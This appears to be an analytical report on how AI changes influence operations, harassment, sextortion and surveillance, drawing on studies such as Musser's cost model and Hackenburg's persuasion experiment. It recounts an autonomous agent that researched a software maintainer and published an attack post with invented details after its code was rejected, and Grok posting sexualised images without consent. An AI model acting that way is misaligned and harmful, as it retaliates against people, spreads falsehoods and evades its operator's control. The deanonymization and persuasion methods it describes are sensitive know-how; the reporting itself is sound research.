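A fraudster can profit from a few victims who each lose a lot of money, but an influence operation has to reach a great many people, even if each only needs to change their mind a little. AI has made propaganda cheaper to write and more fluent, and AI is very persuasive in conversation. But experiments suggest that tailoring an argument to the individual makes it only slightly more persuasive, and most of the operations exposed so far seem to have struggled to find an audience.

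### Copied posts or credible voices

A low-effort way to run a network of fake accounts is to write one message by hand and post it from all of them, a method known as CopyPasta. This can work because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen several times, as *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains. But identical posts are easy to spot. According to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, investigators generally find such networks by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be a coincidence.

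The alternative was to create personas or news outlets that readers would trust, which took skilled writers who knew the language and the audience. Around the 2016 US election, a team of 400 at Russia's Internet Research Agency ran 470 pages, accounts and groups. At their height they published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, and they reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. It isn't clear that they changed many minds. On Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

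With LLMs, influence operations no longer need to copy the same text across accounts. UNITED24 Media reported that in a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed, one prompt produced seven draft posts, six of which appeared on different X accounts. An investigator searching for repeated text would miss these posts, although other patterns, such as posting times, might still connect the accounts.

### What an LLM saves on writing

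Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much money LLMs could save propagandists. Job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which works out to an average of $0.44 a post. An LLM could write a post for about a cent, but in 2023 someone usually had to check it. Using an LLM and a human reviewer is cheaper than writing by hand if

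(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, and α is how many times faster it is to review a post than to write one. IC is the cost of running the model for one post, and p is the share of its posts that are usable. Since IC is tiny, the condition is roughly α > 1/p. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, the LLM saves money as long as more than one post in four is usable.

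Musser's average estimate of the break-even point was also one usable post in four. If three in four were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, or two-thirds of its writing costs, though plausible savings ranged from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Today's models rarely write an unusable post, so most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. Propagandists who skip the review pay about one cent per post instead of 44.

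Musser also asked whether AI companies could wipe out these savings by banning propagandists, assuming that a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to get around each ban. If there were only one LLM and 75% of its posts were usable, the company behind it would have to catch about 4% of the posts to make writing by hand cheaper. But if the propagandist could switch to an open-weight model that was nearly as good, bans could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

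The model covers only the cost of writing. Musser warns that maintaining fake accounts and finding ways to distribute the posts may cost more than writing them. If writing took up a fifth of an operation's budget (an invented share), an LLM that cut the cost of writing by 70% would save only 14% of the total.

### Does it help to know who you are persuading?

Propagandists might gain more from better persuasion than from lower costs. Early results suggested that AI tailoring could help them persuade. Across seven small studies of marketing, politics and health, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that ChatGPT could write messages that matched people's psychological traits and influenced their attitudes.

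In the largest test so far, personalisation mattered little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the LLMs moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

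The researchers tried several ways of personalising the arguments. In the simplest, they told the LLM what the participant thought about the issue and why. In others, they trained models on earlier conversations and nine facts about each participant, such as age and political party. The table compares the average gain from personalisation with the gains from other changes.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
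|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

Personalisation increased the average effect by about 5%, and none of the methods added more than one point. But in the German phishing test, tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, possibly because a phishing email has to look as if it was meant for the recipient, whereas a good argument about housing policy may work on almost anyone.

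A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. In half the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between people. Without it, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters did no better when they had the information.

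Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information about its opponents than without it (p = 0.04). Their *Author Correction* (2026) attributed that figure to a calculation error and changed it to p = 0.07. Their best estimate is still that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. The experiment therefore shows that a personalised GPT-4 can beat human debaters, but not that personalisation was the reason.

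After the correction, the two studies' results no longer clearly conflict. If people's opinions typically differ from the average by 25 to 30 points, a gain of 0.43 points raises the odds by about 3%, which is within Salvi's interval. Salvi and colleagues had only about 150 debates of each kind, so they could easily have overestimated a small effect.

Personalisation may also have been more useful in their experiment. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had room for few arguments, and information about the opponent's background could have helped it choose them. Hackenburg's models had room for many arguments and could infer people's views from their replies. Nobody has tested this explanation. Hackenburg's small gain also came from dialogue, so the difference between the results can't simply be that personalisation works better in dialogue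 than in single messages, as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggested it might.

The conversation itself made a much bigger difference. It was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Before LLMs, a campaign could send everyone the same leaflet, but it needed a canvasser for every conversation. An AI can now hold those conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions.

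Propagandists don't need the best models for this. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The most persuasive models tended to pack in facts, or claims that looked like facts. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A propagandist would hardly mind the inaccuracy, but lying didn't seem to help, since a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one told to use real facts.

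### Will anyone stay for the conversation?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is that few people may want a long political discussion with an AI. They paid their participants, who could have collected the fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes, so they seem to have been interested. Still, they had signed up for a survey, which is different from answering a stranger on social media.

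The total effect depends heavily on how many people are willing to talk. A conversation is about one and a half times as persuasive as a message, so it changes more opinion overall only if the number of people who take part is more than about two-thirds of the number who would read the message. Most people will glance at a short post, but far fewer would argue with a stranger for nine minutes.

A rough calculation suggests that wages were never the main limit on influence operations. Suppose a government wants to move the average opinion of 50 million adults by one point for at least a month. In Hackenburg's experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about ten points, and about four of those remained a month later. The government would therefore need 12.5 million conversations, which at nine minutes each would take 1.9 million hours. At $5.47 an hour, the middle of Musser's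 range, paying people to hold these conversations would cost about $10 million, assuming they were as persuasive as the AI.

A government could afford that. Musser cites public contracts showing that states paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations in less than two years. It would have been harder to find nearly a thousand full-time workers who were fluent in the language and good at persuasion. AI solves that problem, but the government would still have to get 12.5 million strangers to discuss politics.

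Covert operations have reportedly begun using AI to hold two-way conversations with the public, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. But most of what is known about real operations concerns articles and posts.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

DC Weekly, a website run as part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied the nearly 23,000 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles almost word for word from a few other outlets. After that, its operators used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories. They sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, including one about an article's "cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians".

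After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months beforehand, and covered a wider range of topics. To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

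AI appears to have let the site publish more without losing quality, seemingly by relieving a shortage of material rather than by saving work. The operators had previously copied articles, which is even less work than having an AI rewrite them, but they could only copy articles that already had the slant they wanted. With AI, they could take a story from Fox News or Russian state media and add the slant themselves. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

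The study doesn't show how many people read the extra articles. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, did repeat on social media the site's false story that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues describe the site's false stories as "carefully crafted", and think that its ordinary news served mostly to make the site look genuine. If so, AI produced the ordinary news in bulk, while the stories that mattered were few enough for people to write by hand.

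### What recent operations used AI for

OpenAI said in its first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), that its services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in an article carried by LAist that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better, but didn't solve their main problem, which was getting the content in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

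Two campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) support Nimmo's view. The first was a Russian campaign in Latin America that mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. It ran a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center and hired local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees wrote much of what the centre published, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings, and some of the claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

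The campaign's greatest success needed very little text. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found a local news report of one such event. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting that people who professed support for Bandera be banned from entry. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The details may be unreliable, because the operators also claimed credit in their reports for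 events they had nothing to do with.

The second campaign was Iranian and made more use of AI for writing. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. That is only about one a month for each invented journalist, and a single busy freelancer could have written them all. AI's main contribution was convincing English. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce it a few years ago.

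The same operators also produced social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. Poor writing is unlikely to be the reason, since they had the same AI for both tasks. The articles could reach their publishers' existing audiences, including one publisher's nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while the comments had to attract readers on their own. OpenAI similarly found that planting stories in established outlets reached more people than using fake accounts. However, publication didn't always require fooling an editor. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without review.

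Another Russian operation relied on other people's reputations rather than their audiences. The International Burke Institute called itself a community of experts based in Israel, and listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that none of them had heard of the institute. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts, but apparently copied much of the institute's academic work from real scholars. Despite this elaborate front, the campaign seems to have reached few people. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* reports that some of its channels on the messaging app Telegram had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

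Other propagandists use AI to do more of what they did before. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by the social media analysis company Graphika, describes campaigns that mass-produce crude, repetitive posts and get minimal engagement. Large operations still need people. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI calls a Chinese law-enforcement campaign against dissent "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

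Some people win large audiences with AI-written political content. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reported on American "ghost creators", whose sensational videos attacking Democrats reach millions of viewers. This is a business, not a covert state campaign, and it hardly needs tailoring because it reaches its audience with nearly identical videos. AI writes the scripts, and human actors present them.

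### Could AI personas build their own audience?

Schroeder and colleagues think AI could soon overcome the limits that held back the Internet Research Agency. They describe a "malicious AI swarm", a group of AI agents that keep their identities for months, remember past conversations and work towards a shared goal with little human oversight. Each agent would write in its own style and adapt to the people it talked to. The swarm could join many communities, test different messages on them and spread the ones that worked.

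We can infer little about this danger from the persuasion experiments, because they tested one AI making an argument. A swarm would instead pose as many independent people. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others around them seem to think, so if fifty apparently unconnected members of a forum come to the same view, a reader may take that view more seriously than if one member had argued for it well. Schroeder and colleagues call this false agreement "synthetic consensus". Creating it requires tailoring messages to each community's slang and concerns, but not to each reader.

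The disagreement is partly about why the Russian campaign of 2016 had so little measurable effect. Schroeder and colleagues blame the cost and slowness of human work, though they add that the Russians may also have wanted to spread distrust, which is harder to measure. But if Nimmo is right that distribution is the main problem, more writing wouldn't have helped much, because the agency already published plenty and most Twitter users saw hardly any of it.

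But distribution depends partly on labour. One way to gain an audience is to spend months in a community, being helpful and getting to know people. Few propagandists could do that in thousands of communities at once, but AI agents could. In the texting experiment by Gressel and colleagues, an AI won strangers' trust within a week, although the volunteers had agreed to chat every day. If AI personas can do the same with people who haven't agreed to chat, cheap labour would make attention easier to get too.

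The campaigns that investigators have exposed show little sign yet that cheap tailoring makes influence operations more effective. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because an effective swarm of AI-run accounts would be hard to tell from a group of real people, and OpenAI can't see what propagandists do with open-weight models. Platforms could check by counting how many genuine users had followed or replied to the AI-run accounts they remove. If those numbers rose from year to year, that would suggest AI personas were getting better at attracting an audience.

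Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional and point out that people may respond by moving to smaller groups or relying more on outlets they already trust. That would make it harder for unknown personas to reach people, but it would also make established names more valuable to propagandists, who have already begun to steal them. Some readers, such as officials who have to consider every public comment on a proposed rule, can't protect themselves by ignoring strangers.

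## Has AI made it easier to harass or extort private individuals?

Harassers depend much less than propagandists on getting strangers' attention, because they can do harm by reaching only the victim. AI has made it far easier to fake sexual images of real people, and people have done so on a huge scale. The evidence that AI has increased blackmail or long, well-informed campaigns of abuse is much weaker.

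Harassers used to face a tradeoff between quality and scale. A mob could send someone a thousand insults, but most would be crude and interchangeable, because few people in the mob knew anything about the victim. A stalker could find out where one person worked, who their friends were and what would hurt them most, but that might take weeks, and few people would spend that long on a stranger.

Most harassers want revenge, attention or amusement, so Herley's condition that an attack must make money doesn't apply to them directly. They still have to decide whether the abuse is worth the effort. Suppose that in a city of 100,000 people, ten would spend 20 hours humiliating someone they disliked, and 1,000 would spend 20 seconds (these figures are invented). If AI cuts the work from 20 hours to 20 seconds, the number of offenders rises a hundredfold, even though nobody has become crueller. AI's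 main effect on harassment may therefore be to turn more people into offenders, whereas in fraud it mostly helps each criminal reach more people.

Harassers also don't have to get money past a bank, and they usually already know whom they want to hurt, so they don't have to search for targets. Only the effort, their conscience and the fear of being caught hold them back.

### Sexualised fake images

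Faking a convincing sexual picture of a particular person used to take skill and time, but an AI image tool can now make one from a photograph in a few seconds. In late December 2025, many users of the social network X began asking its built-in AI chatbot, Grok, to undress or sexualise women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, separately estimated how many were sexualised.

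| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | about 11 days from 29 December |
| Images posted by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | random sample of 20,000 |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men and children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

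Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether these were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI in its analysis and counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Both samples are large enough that chance hardly affects the totals, which depend much more on how "sexualised" is defined. CCDH included images of anyone in underwear or swimwear.

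CCDH also did not assess whether the people in the pictures had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users must have edited pictures of themselves, as X's owner, Elon Musk, did when he posted an image of himself in a bikini. But a much smaller study suggests consent was often missing. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts connected with these images, and that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. That share may not hold for all 3 million images, but the number made without consent was probably very large.

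The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies about 23,000 in total. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages could widen it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the result as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates CCDH's finding, because 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and some of the images may have shown children in swimwear without meeting the legal definition of abuse material.

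For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than a picture, so the totals aren't equivalent, but Grok produced dozens of times as many pictures in nine days as the forum had videos. The people targeted with Grok included influencers, actresses, and people who appeared to be everyday users of X.

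The surge depended on publicity as well as on how easy the pictures were to make. Conger and colleagues say interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk shared his bikini picture and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body added. Making such a picture was presumably just as easy the day before. Musk's posts showed millions of people what Grok could do, and may also have made it seem acceptable.

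X significantly reduced the number of images by adding a small cost. On 8 January, it limited image creation through Grok's public account to some paying users. The next week, X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. But some of the abuse may only have moved out of public view, because the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the app reportedly still undressed real people. Reuters later found that Grok would make sexualised images even when users told it that the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

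Regulators opened investigations quickly but have been slow to finish them. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January. By mid-October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had narrowed to X's duties on illegal content and had not reached a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

On 26 January, the European Commission announced its investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

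The EU has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular websites for making these images were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the websites' availability shows that such images remained easy to make after Grok's public account stopped making them.

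### Blackmail with sexual images

In sextortion, a blackmailer threatens to publish sexual images of a victim unless the victim sends money or more images. When money is the aim, the same profit calculations apply as in fraud. The blackmailer has to choose targets, hold conversations and collect payments. Until recently, they also had to obtain a compromising image, usually by persuading the victim to send one.

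AI can remove that last step. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children collects reports of child exploitation in the United States. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which a child refused and the offender responded by creating a fake explicit image of the child to use as blackmail. Refusing may no longer protect a child from this threat.

NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion of children in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC, 2026), but it has not published how many involved an offender who used AI. The consequences can be terrible even without AI. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says at least three dozen American teenage boys are known to have killed themselves after being victims of financial sextortion.

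Reports that do involve AI have risen much faster, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but few seem to be about blackmail. Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after finding possible abuse images in data for training AI. Those reports contained no information about offenders or victims that police could act on. NCMEC sorts the others as follows.

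| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user altering or otherwise using AI on an abuse file, with no text prompt | 145,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little detail to say what | 133,000 |
| A user uploading a file and trying to generate abuse material from it | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI abuse material | 7,000 |
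| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

All these figures are minimums. Even without Amazon, AI reports rose about fivefold in a year, while reports of financial sextortion rose by 37%. If AI were driving sextortion, the two might be expected to grow at more similar rates, though companies detect and report them differently. The largest category in the table covers people using AI on abuse files, which is a serious crime but does not necessarily involve threatening anyone.

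A change in the law makes even the 37% hard to interpret. The REPORT Act of 2024 requires companies to report the online enticement of children, the category that includes sextortion, and reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025. NCMEC says the law contributed to that rise, and the law probably raised the sextortion count too. But NCMEC also says many offenders are moving conversations to encrypted apps, where companies can see less, so NCMEC may be missing more cases than before.

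NCMEC received more than 5,700 reports from victims themselves in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. These reports cover every kind of child exploitation, and greater awareness may have led more children to come forward. But they are less affected by companies' reporting requirements, so the increase is a reason to think that the harm itself has grown, along with the number of company reports.

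Sextortion had already changed before most of these AI reports. Fallon McNulty of NCMEC told Axios, for *AI's darkest turn* (2025), that in late 2023 the organisation noticed blackmailers working much faster than before, when their contact with a child had lasted days or even years. AI may have helped, but the usual scheme works without it. NCMEC describes offenders who use fake accounts to persuade boys to send an image, then immediately demand money. Much like the ransomware described earlier, this is a crude attack that works on many people.

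The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, recorded a 26,385% increase in AI-generated abuse videos in a year, according to HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge*. That is about 265 times as many, but without the starting number we can't tell whether the total rose from 10 to 2,650 or from 1,000 to 265,000. The figure also measures videos found, not children blackmailed.

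NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse images. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life, and NCMEC is also tracking cases in which classmates made the images. This fits the idea that easier tools create new offenders. A teenager who would never have learned to edit photographs can now humiliate a classmate on impulse. The harm can spread through a whole country's schools even if each offender targets only one classmate.

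These counts leave out adults, whom AI may affect differently. Adults can also be blackmailed with fakes, but as people learn how common fakes are, victims of any age may find it easier to deny that an image is real, which could eventually make blackmail less profitable. That would do little to reassure a frightened 14-year-old, and it wouldn't stop someone who only wanted to humiliate their victim, since an image can be degrading even when everyone knows it is fake.

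### An AI agent's attack on a software maintainer

To harass someone with AI-generated images, an attacker only has to know what the victim looks like. Written attacks work better if the attacker has studied the victim, and a case from February 2026 suggests that AI can now do that studying without much help.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. When an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to the code, Shambaugh rejected it, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explained that the project required a human to be involved in new code, and that he had reserved this task to help beginners learn.

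MJ Rathbun was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up agents and leave them to work. Its post of about 1,100 words combined research on Shambaugh with invented details. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. This was only his impression, but it suggests that the post persuaded some readers.

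The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. They said they had set it up as a "social experiment" to contribute to scientific software, had sent it mostly replies of five to ten words, and had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. They also wrote that they did tell the agent what to say, but that sentence sits between two denials, so they probably left out the word "not".

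The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It contained instructions to have strong opinions, to support free speech and not to "stand down" when right. It had no instruction to harm anyone, and it included an instruction not to be an "asshole". The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, and the agent could edit the file.

After examining the evidence, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent.

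The best evidence that the agent acted autonomously is the account's activity. Shambaugh found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, which a person could hardly have done, and had published the post eight hours after starting. But this shows only that software was doing the work, and the operator could have sent it a message at any point in those eight hours. The operator, who is anonymous and left the agent running for six days after the attack, also has an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh's 75% is a careful judgement, but nobody can check it because no logs of the messages between the operator and the agent are public.

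Both explanations have much the same implication for the tradeoff between quality and scale. Producing a researched attack on a named person took the operator a sentence or two if they ordered it, and no effort if they didn't. Shambaugh argues that one malicious person could previously ruin only a few lives at a time, but could now affect thousands with a hundred agents.

AI has plausibly made it easier to harass or extort private individuals, though one case can't establish this. Shambaugh's story spread partly because nothing like it had happened before, and few people would read the thousandth such post. Damaging someone's reputation requires finding readers, as propaganda does, but far fewer of them. A false accusation can do lasting damage even if the only person who finds it is an employer deciding whom to hire.

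Shambaugh was also unusually hard to hurt. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers' websites, and he had time to write a reply the same day. He immediately recognised that the author was an AI agent and not an obsessive who might come to his house. Someone without that knowledge might have been much more frightened.

### Most harassment needs no AI

A sceptic could accept all this and still think that AI has changed little for most victims. Anyone can type an insult in seconds, so AI saves little effort there. A former partner who wants to torment someone already knows their address, friends and fears, and doesn't need software to research them. Sextortion works well enough without fake images. Like the email hijackers of 2019, many harassers may see no reason to use more elaborate methods.

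I think the sceptic is probably right about insults and about abuse by people who know their victims well, except where it involves images. For a stranger with a grudge, AI removes more of the work. It could research the victim and write to them every day in a different voice. It might also help the stranger to identify a victim who writes anonymously, or to file many vexatious lawsuits against them. But it is hard to find evidence that this is common. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog said they deleted a social media page after a stalker set up 300 bots that used their personal information to insult them. Nobody has verified the story, and a simple program could have sent prepared insults without an LLM.

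Safety rules may be one reason such campaigns are not more visible. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write attacks like the one on him when people ask through the companies' websites. But that protection was limited in his case because the operator switched between models from several companies, and no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

Surveys of victims could measure the change better than any of the counts above. The Grok estimates count images, so a thousand pictures of one woman count the same as one picture each of a thousand women. NCMEC's totals depend on what companies look for and how they label it. NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted them had flagged only about 11,000.

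A useful survey would include the same questions every year about whether anyone had made a fake sexual image of the respondent or threatened to publish one, and whether the respondent knew the offender. It would include separate questions about real images and abusive messages, to show whether AI was adding to older kinds of abuse or replacing them. Someone who sees a naked picture of themselves that nobody took knows it is fake, whereas a fraud victim may not know whether AI wrote a letter.

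## Can spies and hackers now pay close attention to everyone?

People whose messages a spy agency reads, or whose files a thief copies, often never find out, unlike victims of harassment. Most people used to have some protection from both, because agencies and thieves held far more material than their staff could read. AI can now do much of that reading for a small fraction of the cost. Some governments and criminals already use it this way, though most of the known targets are people and organisations they had a particular reason to choose.

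### Collecting information became cheap before reading it did

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what it cost the FBI to track a suspect's car for 28 days. Following it secretly took five cars with an agent in each, at $275 an hour. With a radio beeper hidden on the suspect's car, two agents in one car could follow it for about $105 an hour. A GPS tracker needed agents only to install and remove it, and cost 36 cents an hour.

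Bankston and Soltani were responding to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that police had carried out a search by putting a GPS tracker on a suspect's car. In a separate opinion, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". This is close to Surden's argument about implicit safeguards. Bankston and Soltani tried to turn it into a rule, suggesting that courts should treat a new technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. The GPS tracker would easily meet that threshold, though the beeper would not.

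These estimates include the cost of collecting the data but not of reviewing it. Suppose the FBI put trackers on 10,000 cars for 28 days, and agents spent half an hour (an invented figure) reviewing each car's movements for each day. The tracking would cost $2.4 million. Reviewing the data would take 140,000 hours, or a year's work for 54 agents, and cost another $7 million. Phone calls and messages take much longer to understand than a map of someone's journeys, so an agency that could record everybody still had to choose whom to listen to.

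AI lowers this second cost. Carlini and colleagues gave an LLM 680 audio recordings, about 23 hours in total, from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Processing them cost up to $15, or roughly 65 cents an hour. By Bankston and Soltani's estimate, an FBI agent costs $50 an hour, about 77 times as much. The model found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, including one about inventing a reason to shut down a power plant. But Carlini and colleagues don't report how many it missed, so the test doesn't show that it finds such conversations as well as an agent would.

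### Public facts that were hard to put together

Practical obscurity is the protection people get when facts about them are public but take a lot of work to find or assemble. The paper court records that Surden described had this protection until they went online. Many documents kept some of it even after going online, because ordinary search software works poorly on handwriting and bad scans. In March 2025, the US government released 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of President Kennedy, some of which contained people's social security numbers. Carlini and colleagues found 142 of these numbers with conventional tools and 708 with an LLM.

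Practical obscurity also protects people who post online under invented names. Over several years, someone might mention their city, their profession and a conference they attended. No single detail identifies them, but the details together might, if someone made the effort to collect them and compare them with public profiles. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do this work.

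The researchers needed people whose identities they could check, so they started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. An LLM summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person. It correctly identified 226 of them (a recall of 67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%.

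Each search cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. Lermen and colleagues say the same work could take a human investigator hours.

They also built a more systematic method for searching large sets of accounts. It summarises what each account reveals, makes a shortlist of similar profiles, and has an LLM pick the best match and rate its confidence. The table shows their main results.

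| What the software had to match | Possible matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users to real people | The open web | 67% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists to real people | The open web | 27% | 82% |
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit users' posts to their own posts a year or more later | 10,000 | About 33% | 99% |
| Reddit users' film reviews in one forum to their reviews in others | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

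An older method, designed for matching film ratings, found only 0.1% of the LinkedIn users at any useful level of precision. Even with an LLM, success depended heavily on how much people had revealed. At 90% precision, the software matched 3% of the Reddit users who had mentioned just one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

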